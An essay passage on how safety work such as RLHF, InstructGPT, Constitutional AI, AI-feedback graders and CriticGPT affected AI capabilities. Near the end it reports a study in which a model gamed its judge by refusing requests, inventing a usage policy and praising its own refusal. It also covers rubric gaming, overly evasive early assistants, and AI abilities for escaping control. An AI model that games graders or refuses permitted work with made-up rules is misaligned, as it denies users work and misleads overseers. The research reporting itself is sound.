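The best study of GPT-3's effect on rivals is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by the think tank Rethink Priorities in 2022. It found that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a similar model, but seemed not to have realized how useful it would be or how predictable the benefits of scale were. The scaling-law paper and GPT-3 provided that insight, which suggests they sped up rivals, but companies with everything else in place would probably not have taken long to reach it themselves.

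The study's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up the two companies' work by six months, with a 90% confidence interval of one to 18 months. It also estimates that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months sooner, and that DeepMind could have published Gopher, its large model, nine months sooner. Both delays seem to have come partly from concern about misuse. If so, having cautious people at leading laboratories did slow the spread of the technology somewhat.

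Other evidence suggests that rivals might have waited longer. Hao reports that Google's leaders did not act on an internal proposal to pool computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. In 2023 Amodei told Patel that ChatGPT had been a "starting gun" for Chinese companies. Without OpenAI, the same models might have arrived a year or two later, and heavy investment in them later still. A decade's delay seems unlikely given the models that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had already built.

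Some early OpenAI staff defended faster scaling even if it brought powerful AI closer. They worried about a "hardware overhang", in which chips keep getting cheaper while developers hold back. When someone then scales up, capabilities could jump suddenly and leave society little time to adapt. Gradual scaling would use up the spare hardware earlier, while models were still weak. Critics respond that buying more chips encourages manufacturers to make more, so scaling early may not use up the overhang.

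### What funders and founders have said since

In a later interview, Karnofsky acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world because it advanced AI and added to the hype. He agreed that, all else equal, faster progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. He described the board seat as a way to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage.

Anthropic's founders mostly defend their choices, but one of them said in the 2024 conversation that he had been reluctant to leave OpenAI. He wasn't sure that another AI company would be good for the world, and argued for a long time that they should start a non-profit for safety research. He eventually accepted that a non-profit would not have been enough to accomplish their mission.

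Amodei told Patel in 2023 that if staying at the frontier ever cost too much, Anthropic should stop trying and study less advanced models. Anthropic has stayed at the frontier. In April 2026 it announced Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release publicly, and in June it released Fable, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson (2026) found that Fable made rival models "feel small and dumb". He thought the cautious rollout could well have been justified, but also that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business aggressively.

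## Instruction following and ChatGPT

GPT-3 could do many tasks, but users had to word their prompts carefully to get it to do the one they wanted. When OpenAI researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing assignments. InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI's alignment team described in March 2022, wrote the story. That November, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way. Critics of RLHF research cite ChatGPT as their main example of a safety project that sped up the AI race.

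*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) presented InstructGPT as alignment research. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict the next token on a web page, not to follow a user's instructions "helpfully and safely". The team wanted methods that would also work on much more capable systems, but it had a product in mind too. Christiano, who led the team until early 2021, recalls that after the summarization experiments some members began applying the results to OpenAI's products, which led to InstructGPT.

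### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

About 40 contractors supplied the human judgments, after passing a test of how well they recognized sensitive or harmful text. Most of the prompts came from customers who were trying out earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website. The contractors had to write the first prompts themselves, because GPT-3's customers rarely typed plain instructions. The training then had three steps:

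1. Contractors wrote good responses, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used the comparisons to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters.
3. Reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts trained the model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting from the imitation-trained model.

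The training was meant to improve safety, but it mostly rewarded usefulness. While collecting the training data, the team told contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. It reversed the order for the final evaluation, because truthfulness and harmlessness were what it really cared about. Teaching a model when to refuse a request involved difficult design decisions, which the team left for later.

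### What the model gained and lost

Contractors compared the models' responses to prompts from customers whose data the team had not used in training. They preferred the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, and they preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which was the same size, 85% of the time. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not just learned the tastes of those who had.

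Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, and the version trained only by imitation took 4.9, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. The full training therefore added less than 2% to the computing already used for GPT-3, though the contractors' pay was an additional expense. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, alignment was a better investment than larger models. They presented this as good news for safety, but the finding was just as favorable commercially.

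RLHF also lowered the model's scores on some standard tests, which the team called an alignment tax. The scores below are for the largest models, with a few worked examples in each prompt. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a text. SQuADv2 and DROP consist of questions about passages, and those in DROP often need counting or arithmetic.

| Test | GPT-3 | With RLHF | With RLHF and pre-training text |
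|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The team recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning. Training then maximized

average of R(x, y) + γ × average of log π(z)

Here R is the reward after subtracting the penalty for drift, z is a piece of pre-training text, and π(z) is the probability that the model gives to that text. The second term falls if the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, which penalizes it for forgetting what it learned in pre-training. The team set the weight γ at 27.8. Increasing the drift penalty instead worked less well, and even at 100 times its usual strength it did not fully restore the scores of the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Some of the tax remained in the final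 version too. On DROP without worked examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5 and InstructGPT scored 15.2.

The safety results were mixed. On tasks that should use only the supplied text, such as summarizing, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but about as much when the prompt didn't. When asked for toxic text, it produced much more than GPT-3 did. Ouyang and colleagues thought this tendency to follow harmful instructions was perhaps their models' greatest limitation. They expected the same technique could teach a model to refuse, which may be the project's most important safety benefit, although InstructGPT itself didn't provide it.

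### Instruction tuning without a safety purpose

Google researchers had published a simpler way to train models to follow instructions six months earlier, in September 2021. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) wanted models to perform better "zero-shot", meaning from an instruction alone, without worked examples. They said this would bring language models to a broader audience. They rewrote items from more than 60 existing datasets as instructions, covering tasks such as translation and judging the sentiment of film reviews. They trained a model with 137 billion parameters on these instructions and called the result FLAN.

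Wei and colleagues tested FLAN on types of task left out of its training to check that it had learned to follow instructions in general. It beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Models trained on the same data without the instructions did much worse, so the gain didn't come only from practising more tasks. The method hurt the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, perhaps because learning the training tasks used up their capacity.

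BigScience, an open research collaboration involving the company Hugging Face, published a similar model called T0 a month later. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson et al., 2021) describes how 36 volunteers from 24 institutions wrote varied prompts for existing datasets. T0 had 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3, but matched or beat it on 9 of 11 datasets that the team had kept out of training. Anyone could download the model and the prompts.

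OpenAI compared these approaches with its own by training GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 datasets. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time. Both models did about as well as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt. Ouyang and colleagues attributed the gap to the mix of tasks in the datasets. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of OpenAI's customers' requests, while classification and question answering, which are common in academic datasets, made up only about 18%. The test favoured InstructGPT because the test prompts came from the same source as its training prompts. But those prompts also reflected the work customers wanted done, so the result is a reasonable guide to commercial value.

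FLAN and T0 are strong evidence that instruction tuning would have arrived at about the same time without the safety teams, but weaker evidence about the rest of the InstructGPT recipe, which was to collect real requests, pay people to write and rank responses, and then apply reinforcement learning. Any company with paying customers had a reason to try the first two steps. Reinforcement learning was harder to get working, and the alignment team had a head start of several years on it.

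### How much was elicitation

A good prompt could close part of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a prompt that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions, and they used the better one. With that prompt, GPT-3 lost to the largest InstructGPT model 71% of the time, down from 85% without it. InstructGPT could also follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about computer code, though more than 96% of its training data was in English and very little of it involved code. GPT-3 could do these things too, but less reliably. This suggests that the training mostly brought out abilities GPT-3 already had.

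In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta to imitate just 1,000 good responses, with no reinforcement learning. They found 750 of these on websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the others themselves. People judged the model's responses at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, on 65% of 300 test prompts, and at least as good as GPT-4's on 43%. Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, while later training teaches it which style to use with users.

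A weakness of the comparison with DaVinci003 is that the two models had different pre-training, so Meta's model may have been better to begin with. The researchers also chose their examples in 2023, when people already knew what a good AI assistant sounded like. The 1,000 examples were not enough to make the model safe. Only 13 of them dealt with harmful requests, and the model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

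A more exact version of the hypothesis came from Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They measure how much information someone must add to a model to get a given performance:

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model θ

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's parameters. If a short program is enough, most of what the task requires must already be in the model. Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest possible program, but any program that works gives an upper limit. An open model with 32 billion parameters scored below 30% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before any adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised its score to 72.2%.

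Vergara-Browne and colleagues also measured the effects of full post-training. A 3-billion-parameter model with only pre-training needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score, 58.4%. After post-training, its best score was 82.8%, and programs larger than about a kilobyte made little difference. Post-training therefore made existing ability far easier to reach, but it also raised the best score the model could reach. Some of that increase may have come from training on similar problems, because the post-training data included GSM8K's training set.

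A short program may still take a lot of data and computing to find, and the measure counts only the finished program. InstructGPT could therefore have been a small change to GPT-3 that would have taken another company a lot of time and money to discover.

Other studies found limits to the hypothesis. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, counted knowledge as superficial if they could add it by adjusting only a model's output layer, and found that such knowledge wasn't enough for mathematical reasoning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that a change deeper in the network can still be small. *Represented but misread* (2026) traced a decline in some models' judgments to post-training that had altered their early layers, which is more than a change of style.

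Recent work on reasoning suggests that whether post-training creates capabilities or only elicits them depends on the model before post-training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that had seen only error-free mathematics in pre-training and could not learn to correct mistakes from a short round of post-training. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers mostly sharpens the reasoning a model already has, though long training can extend it. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments in which models that already had the separate skills for a task learned to combine them in new ways through reinforcement learning. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that training creates a capability if it extends what the model can reach, whether the developer uses imitation or reinforcement learning.

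InstructGPT's training was short and used tasks that GPT-3 could often do already, so most of its gain probably came from eliciting existing abilities. The argument over ChatGPT was largely about whether something else could have brought out the same abilities.

### Christiano's defence

In January 2023 Christiano, by then at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, published a defence of his RLHF research. He believes that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people rate its actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it to take the ones they rate highly. This could fail if people can't judge the actions, or if a system behaves well until it is too late to correct it. More ambitious schemes such as debate try to solve these problems, but they use many of the same methods. Before 2017 most researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human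 judgments was impractical, so they weren't interested in how it might fail later. A working version let them study real failures and gave safety researchers practice in turning ideas into systems.

He then answered the charge that RLHF made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. He said that RLHF wasn't very important to revenue yet, because imitation worked nearly as well, and that companies would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. He also argued that safety researchers probably account for little of the field's progress, since they are a small part of it and aren't trying to speed it up. In his view, RLHF mostly makes systems more useful and adds little to the abilities that make them dangerous. He compared holding RLHF back to opposing improvements to the tax code so that people will hate taxes more.

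Christiano also thought a delay would achieve less than it seemed to. If models are awkward to use, people underestimate them, and progress is slower at first but more sudden later. He expected most of the effective safety work to happen when systems are close to being dangerous, so he preferred gradual progress to a late jump.

Some critics feared that RLHF hides a model's problems instead of fixing them. He replied that researchers can still train models without it, and that companies would otherwise cover up the same problems with cruder fixes. Others thought RLHF produces more dangerous models than imitation does. He thought this was probably false for equally useful models, but he was uncertain. He accepted that RLHF would have few benefits if the approach could never work on very capable systems, but he didn't find the arguments for that convincing.

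In the discussion that followed, he also conceded that most of the follow-up work hadn't gone well with models of GPT-3's size, and that he had underestimated the size debate would need by a factor of about 100. He accepted that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime, which he thought was the best argument against the work having had much impact. He thought the best argument for harm was about safety researchers helping to train large language models, not about RLHF.

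### Habryka's $10 billion

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit that supports the AI safety community, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, by raising OpenAI's value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited most of this effect to RLHF.

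He later explained how he reached $10 billion. He guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion, that it could vary by about half from year to year, and that successful products explained half of that variation. Successful products would therefore explain between $50 billion and $125 billion. ChatGPT would have to account for 20% of the lower figure or 8% of the higher one to be worth $10 billion, which he thought was about right for the biggest AI product in years. Another participant thought the investment totals were too high, since $50 billion each would be enough for four large companies to employ and equip about 55,000 people apiece.

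Christiano first called the estimate unreasonable. After seeing how broadly Habryka was counting, he said he could probably accept that ChatGPT had raised investment by 2% to 5%. He guessed that its launch had brought human-level AI one to four weeks closer. Habryka guessed eight to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly into building such systems and might intensify the race. Their guesses differed by weeks, much less than the tone of the argument suggested.

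### Testing the two accounts

ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 in more than its use of RLHF. OpenAI built it on GPT-3.5, a more capable model, gave it a simple chat window and let the public use it free. UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Many of them had never tried a language model, so they were reacting to more than two years of progress all at once. Christiano expected public perception to catch up with reality by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

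The evidence on whether imitation would have been enough is mixed. In OpenAI's tests, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to its imitation-only version 73% of the time, a clear improvement but smaller than the one over GPT-3. Christiano had seen comparisons of two later OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, that showed a real but modest difference. OpenAI used reinforcement learning only for text-davinci-003, but it had trained text-davinci-002 partly on responses that people had rated highly. The comparisons therefore show the effect of reinforcement learning rather than of human feedback as a whole.

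Habryka thought that RLHF mattered most for controlling bad behaviour. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that became hostile to some users. He took the hostility as a sign of what happens without RLHF, based on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot. Another participant noted that it repeated itself more than older models without RLHF, which suggests that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Habryka's general point is still a good one, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries more about its worst answers than its average one, and average preference scores are a poor measure of the worst. Training by imitation could probably have produced a popular chatbot, but one that embarrassed its owner more often.

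They also disagreed about the people who built ChatGPT. Christiano believed that it came from a team under John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3 and would have tried something like RLHF anyway. This is plausible, because Schulman had led the 2017 paper that introduced the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT. Habryka objected that Schulman was concerned about safety too, and that only companies with no connection to Christiano's group could show what would have happened without it. He said that no capabilities-focused company had built an RLHF system by then except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. Schulman also worked on InstructGPT, so he is a poor example of independent discovery.

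Google is a better test. It made FLAN by instruction-tuning the pre-trained version of LaMDA, which it had also trained for dialogue. By early 2022 Google had a large model, instruction tuning and a chatbot, but no public product like ChatGPT. Until OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google lacked a reason to hurry more than it lacked a technique. Microsoft announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February.

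OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have had the same effect on the public, launching ChatGPT brought the race forward by only those few months. Without RLHF, OpenAI would have had to either release a less polished chatbot or spend longer on imitation data and filters. A delay of a few months to a year seems most likely, because OpenAI and Google had everything else they needed.

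### The four kinds of gain

InstructGPT's training added little new ability to GPT-3. It was too short to teach the model much, and it made the model worse at some tests. Later reinforcement learning on reasoning is more likely to have created new abilities, but it relies mainly on answers that a program can check.

Elicitation accounted for most of the technical gain, which was large. It also had the most substitutes, since FLAN, T0, careful prompts and fine-tuning on a thousand good examples each achieved part of it.

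The safety team's work made its clearest difference to commercial usefulness. It made a small model more attractive to customers than one over a hundred times larger, and it gave companies a way to discourage answers they didn't want. Rivals would have done the same eventually, but the published evidence suggests that in early 2022 OpenAI was ahead of them in handling the requests customers made.

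ChatGPT had a very large effect on investment and competition, and $10 billion is a believable estimate of the investment it brought forward. RLHF's share of that effect is much smaller. The better underlying model, the free chat window and the decision to launch also mattered, and imitation learning could have replaced part of what RLHF did. Christiano was right that others would have developed RLHF, but he underestimated how much a popular product could change the behaviour of companies that already had the technology.

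## Feedback from AI models instead of people

RLHF works only if people notice when an answer is bad. In early 2022 Anthropic asked its new chat model about the origin of the word "gaol". The model gave a fluent answer with slightly wrong French and Latin roots, and most readers would have needed a reference book to catch the mistakes. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used this example to show the limits of human feedback. People don't penalize errors they miss, so training no longer favours the accurate answer when the errors are subtle enough. The problem gets worse as models come to know more than the people judging them.

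Scalable oversight is safety research into ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check. Many of its proposals use AI models to help judge that work. A company with no interest in safety would want the same help, because human judgments are slow and expensive.

### Anthropic's first assistant

Bai and colleagues used human feedback to train models with up to 52 billion parameters. Some workers asked the models for help and picked the more helpful of two responses. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one.

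The team then used standard tests of knowledge, common sense and story completion to check whether this training had damaged the models' other abilities. Small models got worse. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no worked examples, and scored about the same when it did. The team called this an "alignment bonus" and wrote that its methods "actually enhance the capabilities of large models".

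The models also got better at programming, although the feedback contained almost no code. The team took models already trained on Python, gave them the usual conversational training, and tested them on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The largest model solved more problems after the training, whether it had one try at each or a hundred. This was probably elicitation of existing ability, because putting a couple of code examples in the original model's prompt worked slightly better than the training did. Without that comparison, the gain at a hundred tries would normally suggest new ability.

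Size doesn't fully explain the bonus. InstructGPT was larger and still had an alignment tax, partly on reading and translation tests that Anthropic didn't use. Bai and colleagues note that workers had mostly talked to 52-billion-parameter models, so the feedback may have suited large models best. Still, a laboratory that studied only small models would have concluded that alignment training makes models worse. This supports Anthropic's argument that safety researchers need large models, though a model with 13 billion parameters, less than a tenth of GPT-3's size, was enough to show the effect.

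The assistant had an annoying habit of refusing to discuss controversial subjects, with replies like "I can't answer that". Workers had picked the more harmful response, so the model learned from the data what to avoid but saw no examples of a good reply to a harmful request.

### How Constitutional AI works

Anthropic's next method replaced the human judgments of harm with a model's. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) gives four reasons for developing it: to study AI systems that supervise other AI systems, to stop the evasive replies, to put the assistant's principles in a form people could read, and to avoid collecting new human labels every time the goal changed. Avoiding new labels would save any AI company time and money.

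The researchers began with a model they had trained only to be helpful. One of their examples is a user who wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi.

1. **Critique.** The helpful model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack, which doesn't exist. The researchers tell the same model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its response. It writes that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
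2. **Revision.** The researchers tell the model to rewrite the response without the harmful content. The new version advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble. The model goes through four rounds of critique and revision, each guided by one of 16 written principles chosen at random. The researchers then train a fresh pre-trained model to imitate the revisions, along with helpful responses to ordinary requests.
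3. **AI comparison.** The newly trained model writes two responses to the wifi request. Another model, the feedback model, sees both and a principle, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. It answers a multiple-choice question about which response is better.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** The researchers train a reward model on these AI judgments of harm and on human judgments of helpfulness. The rest is ordinary RLHF.

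The 16 principles are called the "constitution". The reward model was trained on 182,831 comparisons made by AI and 135,296 made by people, so people still supplied 43% of the comparisons.

The feedback model gives a probability for each option, which carries more information than a person's simple choice. If it gives response A a probability of p, the reward model learns by minimizing

loss = −p × log P(A) − (1 − p) × log P(B)

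where P(A) and P(B) are the reward model's own predictions from the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss is lowest when P(A) equals p, which means that the gap between the two rewards is log[p / (1 − p)]. A probability of 0.8 gives a gap of 1.4, and 0.99 gives a gap of 4.6.

When the researchers had the feedback model reason in writing before it answered, its judgments improved. But it then gave almost every answer a probability near 0 or 1, and the assistant learned to respond in extreme ways. The researchers fixed this by limiting the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, which kept the target reward gap in any comparison to about 0.4 or less.

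### What Constitutional AI achieved

Workers who compared the finished assistants found the one trained on AI feedback less harmful than equally helpful ones trained on human feedback. It was almost never evasive and usually explained why it objected to a request. With too much training, it became preachy and added phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies to hostile prompts.

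The comparison was somewhat unfair to human feedback. For the final test, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one, but the human labels were collected earlier, under instructions that probably encouraged evasion. The experiment therefore shows that AI feedback can train a harmless assistant, but not that a model judges harm better than people given the same instructions. The critiques also mattered less than the method's description suggests. They were often inaccurate, and large models did almost as well when they revised without them.

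The safety benefit was still substantial. The method replaced tens of thousands of private labels, which nobody could make sense of, with 16 principles that anyone can read and argue with. It also spared workers some of the unpleasant job of coaxing harmful text out of models. But Bai and colleagues warned that the method would also make harmful systems easier to train, and that companies might release models that few people had observed.

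### Cheaper labels for everyone

Nine months later, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) compared human and AI feedback directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained one set of models on human preferences and another on the preferences of a larger Google model, then asked people to judge the results.

| Result | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of an imitation-trained model | 71% | 73% |
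| Helpful replies preferred to those of the starting model | 63% | 64% |
| Replies to harmful prompts judged harmless | 88% | 76% |

The small differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. In another experiment, a model scored its own replies during training, and people preferred the trained model to the starting model 66% of the time.

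Google studied AI feedback because human labels were expensive, but its work built directly on safety research. Lee and colleagues credit *Constitutional AI* as the first attempt at reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and their data came from OpenAI's summarization project and Anthropic's first assistant. Safety teams probably brought the method forward by months rather than years. Companies would not have overlooked a tenfold saving for long, and by 2023 several had the main thing they needed, a model good enough to judge text.

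### Critics that find errors in code

AI feedback of this kind saves labour, but it doesn't help people judge work that is too difficult for them. OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to supervise systems more capable than people, worked on this problem by training a model called CriticGPT to point out mistakes (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*).

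The team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to record their changes. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew about at least one real bug, they could tell a useful critique from one that only sounded good. The team used the rankings to train a model from the GPT-4 family with ordinary RLHF.

For code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues estimated that catching as many inserted bugs without the special training would have taken about 30 times as much pre-training compute. They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, reviewers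 agreed 24% of the time that it seriously lowered the answer's quality. A second person working without the critic found problems this serious in 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is loose because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged.

The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with it caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, which is a good reason to keep people involved.

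McAleese and colleagues distinguish scalable oversight, which aims to improve the human judge, from self-correction, in which a model criticizes its own work to produce a better answer. The distinction is real but hard to maintain in practice. A critic that finds errors in training data improves that data and then probably the product, although the team couldn't afford to test that last step. *DeepCritic* (2025) presents its critic models both as a means of scalable oversight and as a way for models to refine their own output.

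### Rubrics for tasks without a checkable answer

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but not the quality of medical advice. Many developers now handle such tasks with a rubric, a list of criteria that a model uses to grade each response. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, developed one version at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They had a model write between seven and 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. The simplest form of the reward is

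r = total weight of the criteria that the response meets / total weight of all the criteria

For an invented question about chest pain, the rubric might give a weight of 1.0 to advising the user to call an ambulance, 0.7 to asking how long the pain has lasted, 0.3 to using plain language, and 0.9 to avoiding a drug recommendation. A response that meets every criterion except asking about duration scores 2.2 / 2.9, or 0.76.

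The version that worked best gave the grader the whole rubric and had it give one overall score. Compared with a grader that rated responses from 1 to 10 without a rubric, it raised a small model's score by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The HealthBench figure is less reliable because the same OpenAI model graded both the training and the test, so the trained model may have learned what that grader scores highly. This is much less of a risk with multiple-choice answers. Human expertise still mattered, since rubrics that the model wrote without a reference answer produced clearly weaker results.

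Rubric rewards come only partly from safety research. Gunjal and colleagues wanted to extend the success of checkable rewards in mathematics and code, which owed little to safety research, and they took the idea of rubrics from recent tests of expert knowledge. But Lambert treats rubric rewards as a later use of the systems that developers built for AI feedback, in which models judge responses. Rubric rewards also use the same basic operation as *Constitutional AI*, where a model judges a response by a written principle, and change only the content of the principles, from avoiding harm to giving correct medical answers.

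### How much training relies on model graders

The clearest evidence from a leading developer comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company stopped using conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to check. Instead, the model being trained grades responses using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answers. DeepSeek says this takes only a little human annotation. For tasks that are easy to check, simple rules and test cases are usually enough.

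Model graders have also spread to tasks where other signals exist. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trained agents to write research reports, basing half of the reward on a model's rubric scores and the rest on format, citations and use of the search tool. Software agents can be trained on whether their code passes its tests, but *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used a grader to choose better training examples and got agents that did better on new problems. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment in which a mixture of checkable and rubric rewards worked better than either alone.

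Grading now takes a lot of computing power as well. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale used 32 processors to train a model and another 32 to run the model that judged it. A company that counted AI oversight as safety spending could put half the cost of such a run in its safety budget, even if the run only taught the model to write better stories.

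### Graders that models learn to fool

Liu and colleagues studied what happens when a model trains against a judge for a long time. They used a strong open model from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. The researchers then trained other models to get high scores from the small judges and checked the results with gpt-oss-120b.

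The models trained against the quick judges soon learned to exploit them. Their scores from those judges kept rising while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Giving the quick judges rubrics didn't solve this. The models trained against the reasoning judges earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b too, but when the researchers read the output, they found that one model had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and add a note declaring the refusal appropriate. This model, which had only 8 billion parameters, beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. The researchers had already added rules to the judges' instructions to discourage such tricks.

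Other researchers now plan for this kind of gaming. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for meeting its own criteria may write trivial ones. *AMARIS* (2026) describes a system that reviews a model's output during training and decides whether the rubric needs a "patch", because the model is gaming it, or an "upgrade", because the model is ready for a higher standard. The same system therefore handles both the patch, which resembles safety work, and the upgrade, which resembles capability work.

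Making graders harder to exploit therefore plausibly serves both safety and capabilities. A model that learns to fool its grader has learned a form of deception, and its developer has spent money making it worse. One objection is that every developer therefore has a reason to fix the problem, so a safety funder would be paying for ordinary capability work. Even some safety researchers who favour dual-use projects classify it as capability work.

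The objection is strongest when customers would notice the fault. Customers would stop paying for a writing assistant that invents policies and refuses to write, so its owner would fix the grader quickly. The owner has much less commercial incentive to fix an exploit that raises benchmark scores and that users can't detect, as when a model gives a confident but slightly wrong account of a word's origin. Safety funding is more likely to make a difference when it goes to finding errors that the grader, the benchmark and the customer all miss.

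### Speeding up the abilities that alignment needs

Some safety researchers want to deliberately speed up the abilities that would make AI systems good at alignment research, including reasoning about philosophical and strategic questions that have no known correct answers. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, for example, have argued that AI systems will need such skills before people can hand safety research over to them. They think the handover is safer with less capable systems, so they would improve these skills while raising general ability as little as possible.

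Critics reply that the same weaknesses hold back capability research. Models are bad at messy conceptual problems and unreliable when there is no right answer to check, and fixing either weakness would help in designing the next model. Telling a model to think step by step led to today's reasoning models, though it once looked like a harmless prompting trick. Faster capability progress would also leave less time for work that AI can't speed up much, such as persuading governments to agree to a pause. The critics also doubt that skill is the main obstacle, because a highly skilled AI would be of little use for alignment research if nobody could trust its results.

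Defenders answer, much as Christiano did about RLHF, that a few safety researchers can't add much to general ability, whereas hardly anyone is working on philosophy. These researchers would mostly build datasets and grading instructions rather than invent new training methods. Defenders compare this to teaching a model a rare language, which improves its command of that language but not its reasoning. They also argue that AI feedback helps philosophy more than engineering, because engineers can use checkable rewards. This last argument has weakened now that developers also use model graders to train software agents.

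The defenders' case is strongest for narrow skills with little commercial value, and weakest for reasoning about questions without a right answer, a skill companies badly want. Some defenders worry more about abilities that would help an AI system escape human control, such as finding flaws in its safeguards. Companies have little reason to train these abilities directly, so a small safety project could advance them far more than it could advance skill in programming or mathematics.

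## Checking each step of a model's reasoning

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the same trick fails on almost every other fraction. Language models solve problems better when they write out their working, called a chain of thought, but this working can also be wrong even when the answer is right. Outcome supervision rewards only the final answer, so it would reward the pupil's trick. Process supervision avoids this by rewarding each sound step.

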